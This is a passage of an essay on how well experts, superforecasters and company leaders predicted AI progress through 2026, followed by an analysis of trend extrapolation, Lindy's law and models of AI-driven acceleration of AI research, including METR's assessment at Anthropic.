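The institute began a larger exercise, LEAP, in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how 339 experts from industry, universities and policy answer new questions each month alongside superforecasters and members of the public. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared LEAP forecasts with events up to October 2026. Todd had joined the panel, and he published his own wrong forecasts along with everyone else's.

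| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | Todd | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by 2030 | 75% | – | 50% | 97% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score in 2026 | 14% | – | – | 23% | at least 33% soon after the survey |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue rate, end of 2026 | – | $90 billion | – | – | $100 billion by July 2026 |

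The forecasts were furthest off on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. The median expert forecast a score of 75 percent for 2030, and only 23 percent of experts had a median forecast of 90 percent or more. Models scored 40 percent at the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. If the score followed a logistic curve between those dates, it passed 75 percent around May 2026, roughly four years early.

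The programming result looks almost as dramatic. In a late-2025 survey, the median expert expected models to reach 33 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score shortly after the survey closed. Todd gives a score of 53 percent for the end of 2025.

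But a reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones, so GPT-5.2's advance over what AI models could already do collectively was smaller than its score suggests. The experts' forecast of 14 percent, or about two problems, was still too low by about three.

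The panel's forecasts were closer on time horizons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the longest horizon at 80 percent success was an hour and a half. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That figure already exceeded the public's forecast for the end of the year and was within half an hour of the other two groups' forecasts.

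Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and that experts did better but still underestimated it. The 2022 tournament fits that ranking. The time-horizon survey doesn't, because its superforecasters expected slightly more progress than the experts. They also expected models to handle eight-hour tasks at 80 percent success by 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and a median of 2037 for the public.

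### Enthusiasts who were about right

A different group forecast 2025 much more successfully. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people, recruited mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so they were far more excited about AI than most people.

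| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Their forecasts were too low on Cybench and OSWorld, too high on SWE-Bench Verified, and almost exact on the other two. But the FrontierMath result makes them look more accurate than they were, because OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3, which scored 24 percent, while the survey was open. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, that score was already higher than the median end-of-2025 forecast among people who had answered before the announcement.

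The same people were less accurate about revenue and public opinion. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6 percent did.

Outdated figures explain part of the revenue miss. The survey's organisers gave forecasters a starting value of $4.7 billion, but the correct figure was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, which is still far too low. LEAP's organisers also gave panelists a low starting figure. They said AI assisted with 2 percent of American work hours, but a later version of the research behind that figure gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1 percent. Panelists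 who started from 2 percent could underestimate later use even if they were right about its growth.

### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who came third among the 421 forecasters, published new predictions on 14 January 2026. Her median prediction was that the longest 50 percent time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours. The record at the time was just under five hours.

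Seven weeks later Cotra judged this forecast much too conservative. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a very wide range. Of the 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. She no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. She now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

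By November, METR had measured time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, using harder tasks. Cotra's January forecast, which seemed too low within weeks, turned out to be nearly right. Her revised guess looks too high, though METR's November figure leaves out unreleased models and nobody knows how the new models would have scored on the old tasks. She had based the January forecast on years of data and abandoned it because of a single noisy measurement.

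### A famous theorem, expected in 2054

In December 2024, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* collected predictions from people who had published at leading AI conferences. According to Todd, their median date for AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in September 2026 and, as djbinder recounts, solved another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November.

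Later forecasts were closer but still too slow. In August and September 2025, the median expert in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gave AI a 10 percent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, a 20 percent chance by 2030 and a 60 percent chance by 2040. Todd had given 7 percent by December 2027. He had expected a bigger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the breakthrough. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

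Researchers' answers to questions about distant dates are unstable, so a miss of 28 years may mean less than it appears to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2023 survey in which researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that could do most professions as well as a typical person. When asked about the full automation of labour, they gave a median more than 69 years later. Full automation is a stricter standard, but the gap seems too large for that alone to explain. A median of 2054 may therefore have meant little more than "not soon", but anyone who planned on that basis was still wrong.

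### Predictions by company leaders

Todd finds that company leaders were the only group to expect too much, and only by a little. He estimates that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months. That rule is useful for reading their announcements, but a list of their specific claims shows a worse record than the rule suggests.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small website that tracks prominent predictions, had settled five of its 11 cases by September 2026. Only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad had come true. It counted the other four as misses. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said that AI would write 90 percent of code by the end of 2025. Elon Musk had expected AI to be smarter than any human by then, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had expected AI agents to join the workforce that year. The scientist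 Geoffrey Hinton had said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years.

The website features the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than average. Five cases are also too few to estimate a success rate. Still, the one prediction that came true was about a contest with fixed rules, while three of the four misses were about jobs. Companies can take a long time to reorganise work around a program that has passed a test.

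The economic evidence is consistent with this. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on national income or employment by late 2026, and he reports that none have appeared. Murphy and colleagues found small effects on overall employment as of late 2025, with some signs of reduced hiring for junior jobs in occupations exposed to AI. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists AI's continuing difficulty running a business among the year's main evidence, along with the very rapid growth in AI revenue.

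Spending on AI has affected national income more than its use has. Murphy and colleagues cite the economist Jason Furman's estimate that the AI boom accounted for roughly half of American economic growth in the first half of 2025. Much of that came from companies buying computers and software. This spending raises national income whether or not it later makes anyone more productive, so it partly reflects investors' excitement.

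### The supposed stall of 2025

Excitement about AI dipped in the summer of 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, and it disappointed many people who had expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. In The New Yorker, the computer scientist Cal Newport asked what would happen if AI didn't get much better than it already was.

LEAP's first survey, held that summer, reflected some of this mood. It described three possible worlds in 2030. In the slowest, AI had barely improved on the models of 2025. The average expert's answer was 28 percent for this world and 23 percent for the fastest.

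Murphy and colleagues first presented these figures as probabilities, but the Forecasting Research Institute corrected the description after criticism, according to a discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*. Panelists had instead estimated what share of the panel would choose each world in 2030. Someone who is certain that AI will improve quickly, but expects 28 percent of the panel to deny it, would also answer 28 percent. The survey therefore shows that experts took seriously the possibility that others would expect a plateau, but not how likely they thought one was.

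AI progress didn't plateau. Models' FrontierMath scores and time horizons both kept rising fast. Users who were disappointed by GPT-5 had compared it with their hopes, but measurements at the time showed it was roughly on trend.

LEAP's panelists also became somewhat more impressed. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, they rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average hardly changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

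### How much the scores prove

Enthusiasts have a better record than sceptics on AI capabilities. Williams accepts this, although he doubts that AI will transform the world within a few years. He thinks the best remaining arguments for scepticism concern the speed and scale of change, not its direction.

But the misses are less independent than a table makes them look. Todd's review covers about 18 months, and his explanation for his own errors is that nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster trend of the previous year would continue. A forecaster who guessed wrong about that one question would have been too low on mathematics, programming and time horizons together. If n forecasting errors each have a correlation of ρ with every other, their average is only as informative as that of

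n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent errors. Ten questions with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2 independent ones. The review is strong evidence that most people underestimated this particular period, and much weaker evidence that they will underestimate the next.

The choice of questions matters too. People who write forecasting questions about AI favour benchmarks just beyond models' current reach, and companies aim for the same ones. Several of Epoch AI's forecasters expected quick gains on SWE-Bench Verified because developers target it and announce their scores on it with each new model. On questions about hospital waiting times or the number of successful new businesses, forecasters might well have erred in the opposite direction.

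Being right about next year's benchmarks also doesn't show that someone is right about the next decade. In the 2022 tournament, the institute found no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their beliefs about long-term risks. Among Epoch AI's 421 forecasters, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as those who expected them later.

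Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, describes a similar limit in the most impressive long-range forecast so far, a 2021 account of how AI would develop up to 2026. Its writer, Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of the "AI 2027" scenario, foresaw chatbots, agents, and models that write notes to themselves while they reason. His technical predictions mostly held up, but most of his political and cultural ones did not. Nardo expects politics and the economy to matter more from now on, which would make a good record of predicting capabilities a weaker guide to future accuracy.

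In the 2022 tournament, individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. On AI, where the quantities moved fast, assuming no change would have been very inaccurate. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but even the median didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

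### Claims that someone can check

A forecast is most useful when it includes a quantity, a level and a date. The median expert forecast of 75 percent on FrontierMath by 2030 was badly wrong, but everyone could see the error within a year and adjust. "AI will change everything" and "AI is a bubble" are much harder to correct, because people can go on believing them whatever happens.

A forecast can include a date and a number and still be hard to judge. Amodei's prediction about code had both but didn't specify whose code counted, so a defender could look only at AI companies while a critic included every firm in the world. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a question on a forecasting website, has the opposite problem. It requires an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, whereas LEAP's question also counts substantial help from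 AI. If a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, that could settle LEAP's question but not Metaculus'. In a copy of the Metaculus page from June 2026, the median forecast was December 2035.

Anthropic has also predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits the company for committing to a date, but puts the chance at about 6 percent, using its own more precise definition. It also says Anthropic should ideally have predicted what models would be able to do at stages along the way, which would have let outsiders start checking the forecast well before 2027.

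## Forecasting when the curve cannot decide

Governments, companies and workers have to plan for the next few years of AI, even though its growth so far doesn't show where it will stop. They can use a default rule based only on how long the trend has lasted, or study what drives the trend and estimate how long each driver will last.

### Lindy's law

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, prefers to forecast a trend by studying its causes. When nobody understands them well enough, he recommends Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that things tend to last about as long again as they have lasted so far. He asks readers to imagine a sign at a geyser that gives the time since its last eruption. If the geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago, arriving in the last hour before the next eruption would be an extraordinary coincidence. If it erupted ten minutes ago, another eruption within the hour is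 quite likely.

Alexander dates AI's "scaling era" from 2019, so it was seven years old when he wrote in May 2026. He gives it a 22 percent chance of ending within two more years.

To get that number, suppose that a trend will last T years in total and that we come across it at a random moment, when it is t years old. The fraction of its life that has passed, t/T, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend has at least s years left if T is at least t + s, which means that t/T is at most t/(t + s). So

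P(at least s more years) = t/(t + s)

With t = 7 and s = 2, this is 7/9, or 78 percent, which leaves 22 percent for an earlier end.

The probability is one half when s = t, so the median is seven more years. The mean is infinite, although Alexander writes that the trend should continue for seven more years "on average". The mean equals the total area under t/(t + s), and the area from 0 to s is t × ln((t + s)/t), which grows without limit as s increases. The formula gives a seven-year-old trend a 1 percent chance of lasting at least another 693 years, and such unlikely but very long durations make the mean infinite.

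The formula also assumes that every doubling of length is equally likely, so a trend is as likely to last 10 to 20 years as 100 to 200. If long trends are rarer than that, the probability becomes (t/(t + s))^a, with a above 1. When a is 2, the mean really is seven more years, but the median is only 2.9 years and the chance of an end within two years is 40 percent. Alexander admits that he doesn't know what his choice of distribution means in the case of AI.

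### Where the rule is weak

The answer depends heavily on when the trend began.

| Starting point | Age in May 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| The Dartmouth workshop that founded the field, 1956 | 70 years | 3% |
| AlexNet and the deep learning boom, 2012 | 14 years | 13% |
| Alexander's scaling era, 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| The faster growth in METR's time horizons, early 2024 | 2.3 years | 47% |
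| The first reasoning model, September 2024 | 1.7 years | 54% |

Alexander applies the rule to the time until a trend changes shape, which includes getting steeper. METR's trend got steeper around 2024, so on a strict reading the time should be counted from then. The rule then gives nearly even odds of another change, in either direction, by May 2028.

We could also apply the rule to doublings instead of years. Horizons have gone from a few seconds to 27 hours since 2019, or about 15 doublings, so the median forecast would be 15 more. At METR's latest pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, those would take four and a half years instead of seven.

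We may not be observing the trend at a random moment. People started to argue about an AI plateau when AI became impressive and expensive, which could be late in its growth. Nobody knows whether such arguments tend to begin early or late in a trend's life. If they begin only in the last third, a seven-year-old trend has at most three and a half years left and a 67 percent chance of ending within two years. If they begin only in the first third, it has at least 14 years left.

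The rule also leaves out everything we know about the particular case, so it gives an 80-year-old woman an even chance of reaching 160. Alexander accepts this limit and offers the rule only to people who treat AI as a black box. He aims it at sceptics who expect a plateau soon but have no model of what would cause one. It works well against them, but it gives much less support to a precise figure such as 22 percent.

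### Trends that bent late, and trends that bent

Alexander supports his argument with cases in which experts predicted too early that a trend would flatten, including the failed inflection point of June 2025 and the growth of solar power. Year after year, the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* showed new solar installations levelling off or falling slightly, but they kept growing at about the same rate. If installations grow by 25 percent a year, a forecast that holds them constant is too low by a factor of three after five years. The agency presents its figures as scenarios based on government policies, so part of the error came from assuming that policies would not change.

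The United Nations made a similar mistake with falling birth rates. In countries where rates were dropping steadily, its projections repeatedly showed the decline slowing from about the date of the projection. A birth rate can't fall below zero, so the decline has to slow eventually. Alexander thinks it may have slowed in South Korea in 2025, while rates in Colombia and Chile were still falling.

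Other trends did bend, some abruptly. Intel's 8086 processor ran at 5 megahertz in 1978, and its fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3,800 megahertz in 2004, so clock speeds had doubled about every 2.7 years. At that pace, chips would have passed 600,000 megahertz by 2024, but the fastest desktop processor that year reached about 6,200. For decades, engineers had kept heat under control by lowering the voltage as they made transistors smaller. By 2004 they could not lower it much further without too much current leaking through, and faster chips would have overheated. Under Lindy's law, this 26-year-old trend had only a 7 percent chance of ending within two years, but an engineer who had measured the leakage could have made a much better forecast.

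Chip makers then put several processors on each chip, so total computing power kept growing after clock speed had stalled. A forecaster could have correctly predicted the stall in clock speed and still have been wrong to conclude that computers would stop getting faster.

Energy forecasters have also erred in the opposite direction. In the early 1970s, official projections were that the world would build thousands of gigawatts of nuclear power by 2000, but it had only about 350 gigawatts by then.

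These cases can't show how often trends flatten, because they were chosen for how they turned out. Alexander's "hall of fame" includes only trends that someone wrongly expected to flatten, and processor speeds are cited in arguments like this one because they did flatten. Counting failed forecasts doesn't help much either. If a trend lasts 20 years, someone who predicts its end every year will be wrong 19 times and right once, and someone who always predicts it will continue will have the reverse record. The second forecaster scores better even if the year they got wrong was the only one that mattered.

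A fairer test would choose the trends before anyone knew how they would end. Sood and colleagues' forecasting contest on 25 technologies comes closer, and S-curves beat exponentials in it over five years. But few of those technologies grew as fast as AI. Past trends therefore don't justify a strong default in either direction, which makes it more important to look at causes.

### How long the inputs can keep growing

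AI developers make better models by using more computing power, which requires money and electricity, and by finding better data and algorithms. A forecaster can estimate the limits of some of these inputs.

Alexander reports that forecasters who study the inputs in detail expect companies to keep scaling up at the current rate for another few years. A 2024 study by Epoch AI similarly found that companies could probably keep enlarging their biggest training runs about fourfold a year until 2030, when the largest would use some 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-4. The tightest limits were electricity and the supply of advanced chips.

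Money sets a limit that is easy to estimate. Suppose that AI companies spend half a percent of the world's output this year and triple their spending every year. In four years they would be spending 40 percent of it, which no economy could support unless AI had made it much larger. Starting from a quarter of a percent would delay this by less than eight months. Growth this fast reaches any plausible limit within a few years, so the forecaster doesn't need to know the limit exactly.

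Revenue can extend the period by leading investors to pay for more. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd notes that the leading companies' revenue seemed to be accelerating, but mainly because of Anthropic. Now that Anthropic has caught up with OpenAI, its growth might slow to the pace of the whole field. He also warns that the large gain from Anthropic's Mythos model may have come from an unusually big increase in training compute, which the company might not be able to repeat.

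More efficient chips only partly offset the growing demand for electricity. If computing grows fourfold a year and chips do 40 percent more work per unit of electricity each year, the power needed still nearly triples annually.

The limit on data is much less clear, because nobody can count data that hasn't been generated yet. Human-written text may run out within a few years, but models now also learn from problems that a computer can check and from material that other models have written. Alexander points out that researchers keep finding ways past such "data walls" and asks how long they can continue.

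Better algorithms let developers get the same performance from less computing. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the research group Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate that the training efficiency of language models doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of 5 to 14 months. After allowing for other improvements, Forethought puts the doubling time at about six months. Such progress isn't guaranteed. A survey of algorithms of all kinds found that, over several decades, nearly half of the families hardly became more efficient on very large problems.

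Researchers multiply computing power by algorithmic efficiency to get "effective compute". If computing power grows fourfold a year and efficiency doubles every six months, effective compute grows 16-fold a year. If computing power then stopped growing, effective compute could still grow fourfold a year, although algorithmic progress would probably slow too, because researchers need computing power for experiments. The limits on money and electricity therefore suggest slower growth around the end of the decade rather than a ceiling on what AI can do.

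A list of inputs can also mislead because it includes only the sources of growth that forecasters already know about. Someone who listed the inputs to AI progress in 2023 would probably have left out reasoning models. In a 2025 conference talk summarised by AI Engineer, METR's Joel Becker defended straight lines on a logarithmic chart as a default because they had held across large changes of scale. He thought slower growth in inputs could flatten the line, and another advance like the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could steepen it. AI that improves its own software could also steepen it.

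### When AI speeds up AI research

In a plain logistic curve, the growth rate can only fall. Feedback can make it rise. A standard way to model this is

dA/dt = kAʳ

where A is a measure of AI's ability, k sets the initial speed and r sets the strength of the feedback. The time that A takes to double changes by a factor of 2^(1−r) with each doubling. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

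| r | Months for the first four doublings | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6, 8.5, 12, 17 | slower than exponential |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | exponential |
| 1.5 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 | faster than exponential |

In the last row, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into about 20 months, ending at a point mathematicians call a singularity.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows how recent models arrive at a value for r. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that a fixed stock of chips C can run CA automated researchers. The models assume that

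dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ × A^(1−β)

where δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is 1 if twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and lower if they duplicate one another's work. β measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Collecting the powers of A gives r = 1 + λ − β. With a fixed number of chips, growth therefore accelerates only if λ is larger than β.

The paper adds that real growth can't reach a singularity unless the time each loop takes shrinks towards zero. If every new generation of AI takes at least a month to train, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it stays finite. More importantly for the sigmoid debate, the paper argues that an explosion would also hit some limit eventually, and would then look like the start of a bigger S-curve. That limit could be many orders of magnitude above today's AI.

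### What METR measured at Anthropic

The best evidence that feedback has begun is the doubled pace of progress at Anthropic, which METR examined in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare progress in the year from October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025.

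The central estimate was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate dropped to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

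METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Reasoning models, which Epoch AI credits with an earlier acceleration, don't easily explain this one, because they were already about a year old when METR's comparison period ended. But Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, so outsiders have to take the 80 percent largely on trust. The finding also covers only well-specified tasks, the kind that a computer or a language model can grade.

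Mowshowitz says that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. That argument is much harder to defend when Anthropic's internal models are included.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI would have to speed up researchers to double the overall pace of AI progress. Since algorithms are only one source of progress, they would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and computing for experiments matter equally, progress in algorithms rises only with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. They would also use up the easier ideas sooner, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

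Self-reports like these are easy to inflate. Merged code is a firmer measure, and Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. METR (2026) calculated that this implies researchers were at least twice as productive, provided that the code was as good and as concise as before. If coding used to take half of their time, the standard formula gives √8, or about 2.8. This is far below ten, and help with other parts of the job would have to make up the difference.

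### From a faster pace to a date

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, changed its forecasts sharply within days of METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert METR's figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which is close to 2 to the power of 0.8. All the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define such a researcher as AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose its AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

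Their computer model simulates many possible futures. They kept the ones that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026, and in half of those the superhuman researcher arrived by February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May, the median date moved later. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028.

Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecaster had put the chance of a speed-up this large at under 4 percent. The surprise suggests that the model was probably wrong or the measurement too high, and keeping only the matching futures ignores both possibilities. With the same 80 percent share, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall speed-up would put AI's contribution between about 1.2 and 2.4.

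The model's forecast has also changed direction before. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because its estimate of how much AI would help before that point was lower. The acceleration at Anthropic suggests this revision was a mistake. Still, a forecast that moves by years in each direction within a year depends heavily on a quantity nobody has measured well. The agreement among the extrapolations is less reassuring than it looks, because several rely on data from Anthropic.

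### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Progress that doubles its pace won't necessarily keep accelerating. To estimate whether it would, Forethought compared how fast AI software had improved with how fast research effort had grown, measured by the number of human researchers. Software had probably improved faster. That means r in the equation above is probably greater than 1, so progress would accelerate once AI had fully automated the research, even without more chips.

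That comparison could credit researchers with gains that came from computing power for experiments, which grew enormously over the same years. If that growth produced much of the progress, automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would achieve less than the historical record suggests.

Forethought considers this bottleneck, along with the months needed to train each new model. It argues that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so both can also become shorter. A company that doubles its training efficiency can train an equally good model in half the time. But it can't also use the same gain to train a better model, so faster cycles mean somewhat smaller improvements. Forethought concludes that the bottlenecks would slow progress but might not prevent an explosion.

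METR (2026) took a similar position in July, after two of its researchers wrote a paper on the subject with seven economists. They listed shortages of data, computing and experiments among the reasons an acceleration might not last, but did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them. They thought the most uncertain part of their model was how better AI affects the pace of algorithmic progress. Chan and Huamani report that METR later found no bottleneck slowing Anthropic, although Anthropic redacted the analysis.

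Ramez Naam (2026), who also doubts that benchmarks reflect real work, thinks AI's self-improvement loop is far too weak to run away. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, he estimates it would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He argues that progress takes exponentially more resources as ideas become harder to find, so companies may need better AI merely to maintain the current pace. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, likewise accepts that AI is improving itself but expects no sudden takeoff.

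A simple calculation helps to compare Naam's estimate with METR's. Let people and chips alone produce growth at a rate a, and let every unit of growth lead AI to add g more units. Total growth is then G = a + gG, so

G = a/(1 − g)

The loop sustains itself when g reaches 1. If the loop must become five to ten times stronger to reach that point, g is now between 0.1 and 0.2, and AI speeds up progress by only 11 to 25 percent. A lasting 1.7-fold speed-up would require g to be about 0.41.

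METR's finding therefore suggests that Naam underestimated the strength of the loop, but it doesn't refute his conclusion, since 0.41 is still well below 1. Part of the speed-up may also be a one-time gain from researchers starting to use coding agents, which could be large even if the loop is weak. Naam, writing six weeks before METR's report, said that he could be wrong and that better data were needed. We will learn much more from whether the pace keeps rising after everyone has adopted the current tools than from the first doubling.

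### Observations that could settle it

The paths should look different by the end of 2027. The thresholds below start from the 27-hour time horizon that METR measured in November 2026 and from Anthropic's average pace between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Path | METR's 50% horizon in December 2027 | Anthropic's pace during 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Levelling off | under 50 hours | slower than the earlier average |
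| Steady exponential growth | 100 to 600 hours | 1.5 to 2.5 times the average |
| Growth driven by feedback | over 1,000 hours | more than 3 times the average and still rising |

A horizon under 50 hours would mean a doubling time of more than about 14 months, and one over 1,000 hours would mean a doubling time of less than two and a half months. A result between 50 and 1,000 hours would not settle the question. METR (2025) also used the threefold pace as its threshold when it asked forecasters about rapid acceleration from automated research.

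METR may be unable to measure the longest horizons. A thousand hours is about half a working year, and Becker has warned that building and checking such long tasks could take longer than the time between model releases. In that case, the pace at Anthropic is the better test, as long as the benchmarks behind it still contain unsolved problems.

A slowdown would be evidence of a ceiling only if companies had kept increasing their computing power and had not chosen to hold back, as Anthropic's chief executive urged in September 2026.

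Evidence could also count against some of the individual claims. The AI Futures Project will have been wrong about 2027 if the leading companies still depend on human researchers to choose and interpret experiments at the start of 2028, provided there has been no deliberate slowdown. Naam will have been wrong if progress speeds up over three successive generations of models without faster growth in computing or staff. METR's explanation will look weaker if other companies' researchers use equally good AI but their progress doesn't speed up.

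The AI trend alone can't disprove Lindy's law, because the law allows for both an early end and a very late one. Testing it would take a hundred seven-year-old trends, chosen before anyone knows how they will end. If the law holds, about 22 of them will change shape within two years, and about half within seven.
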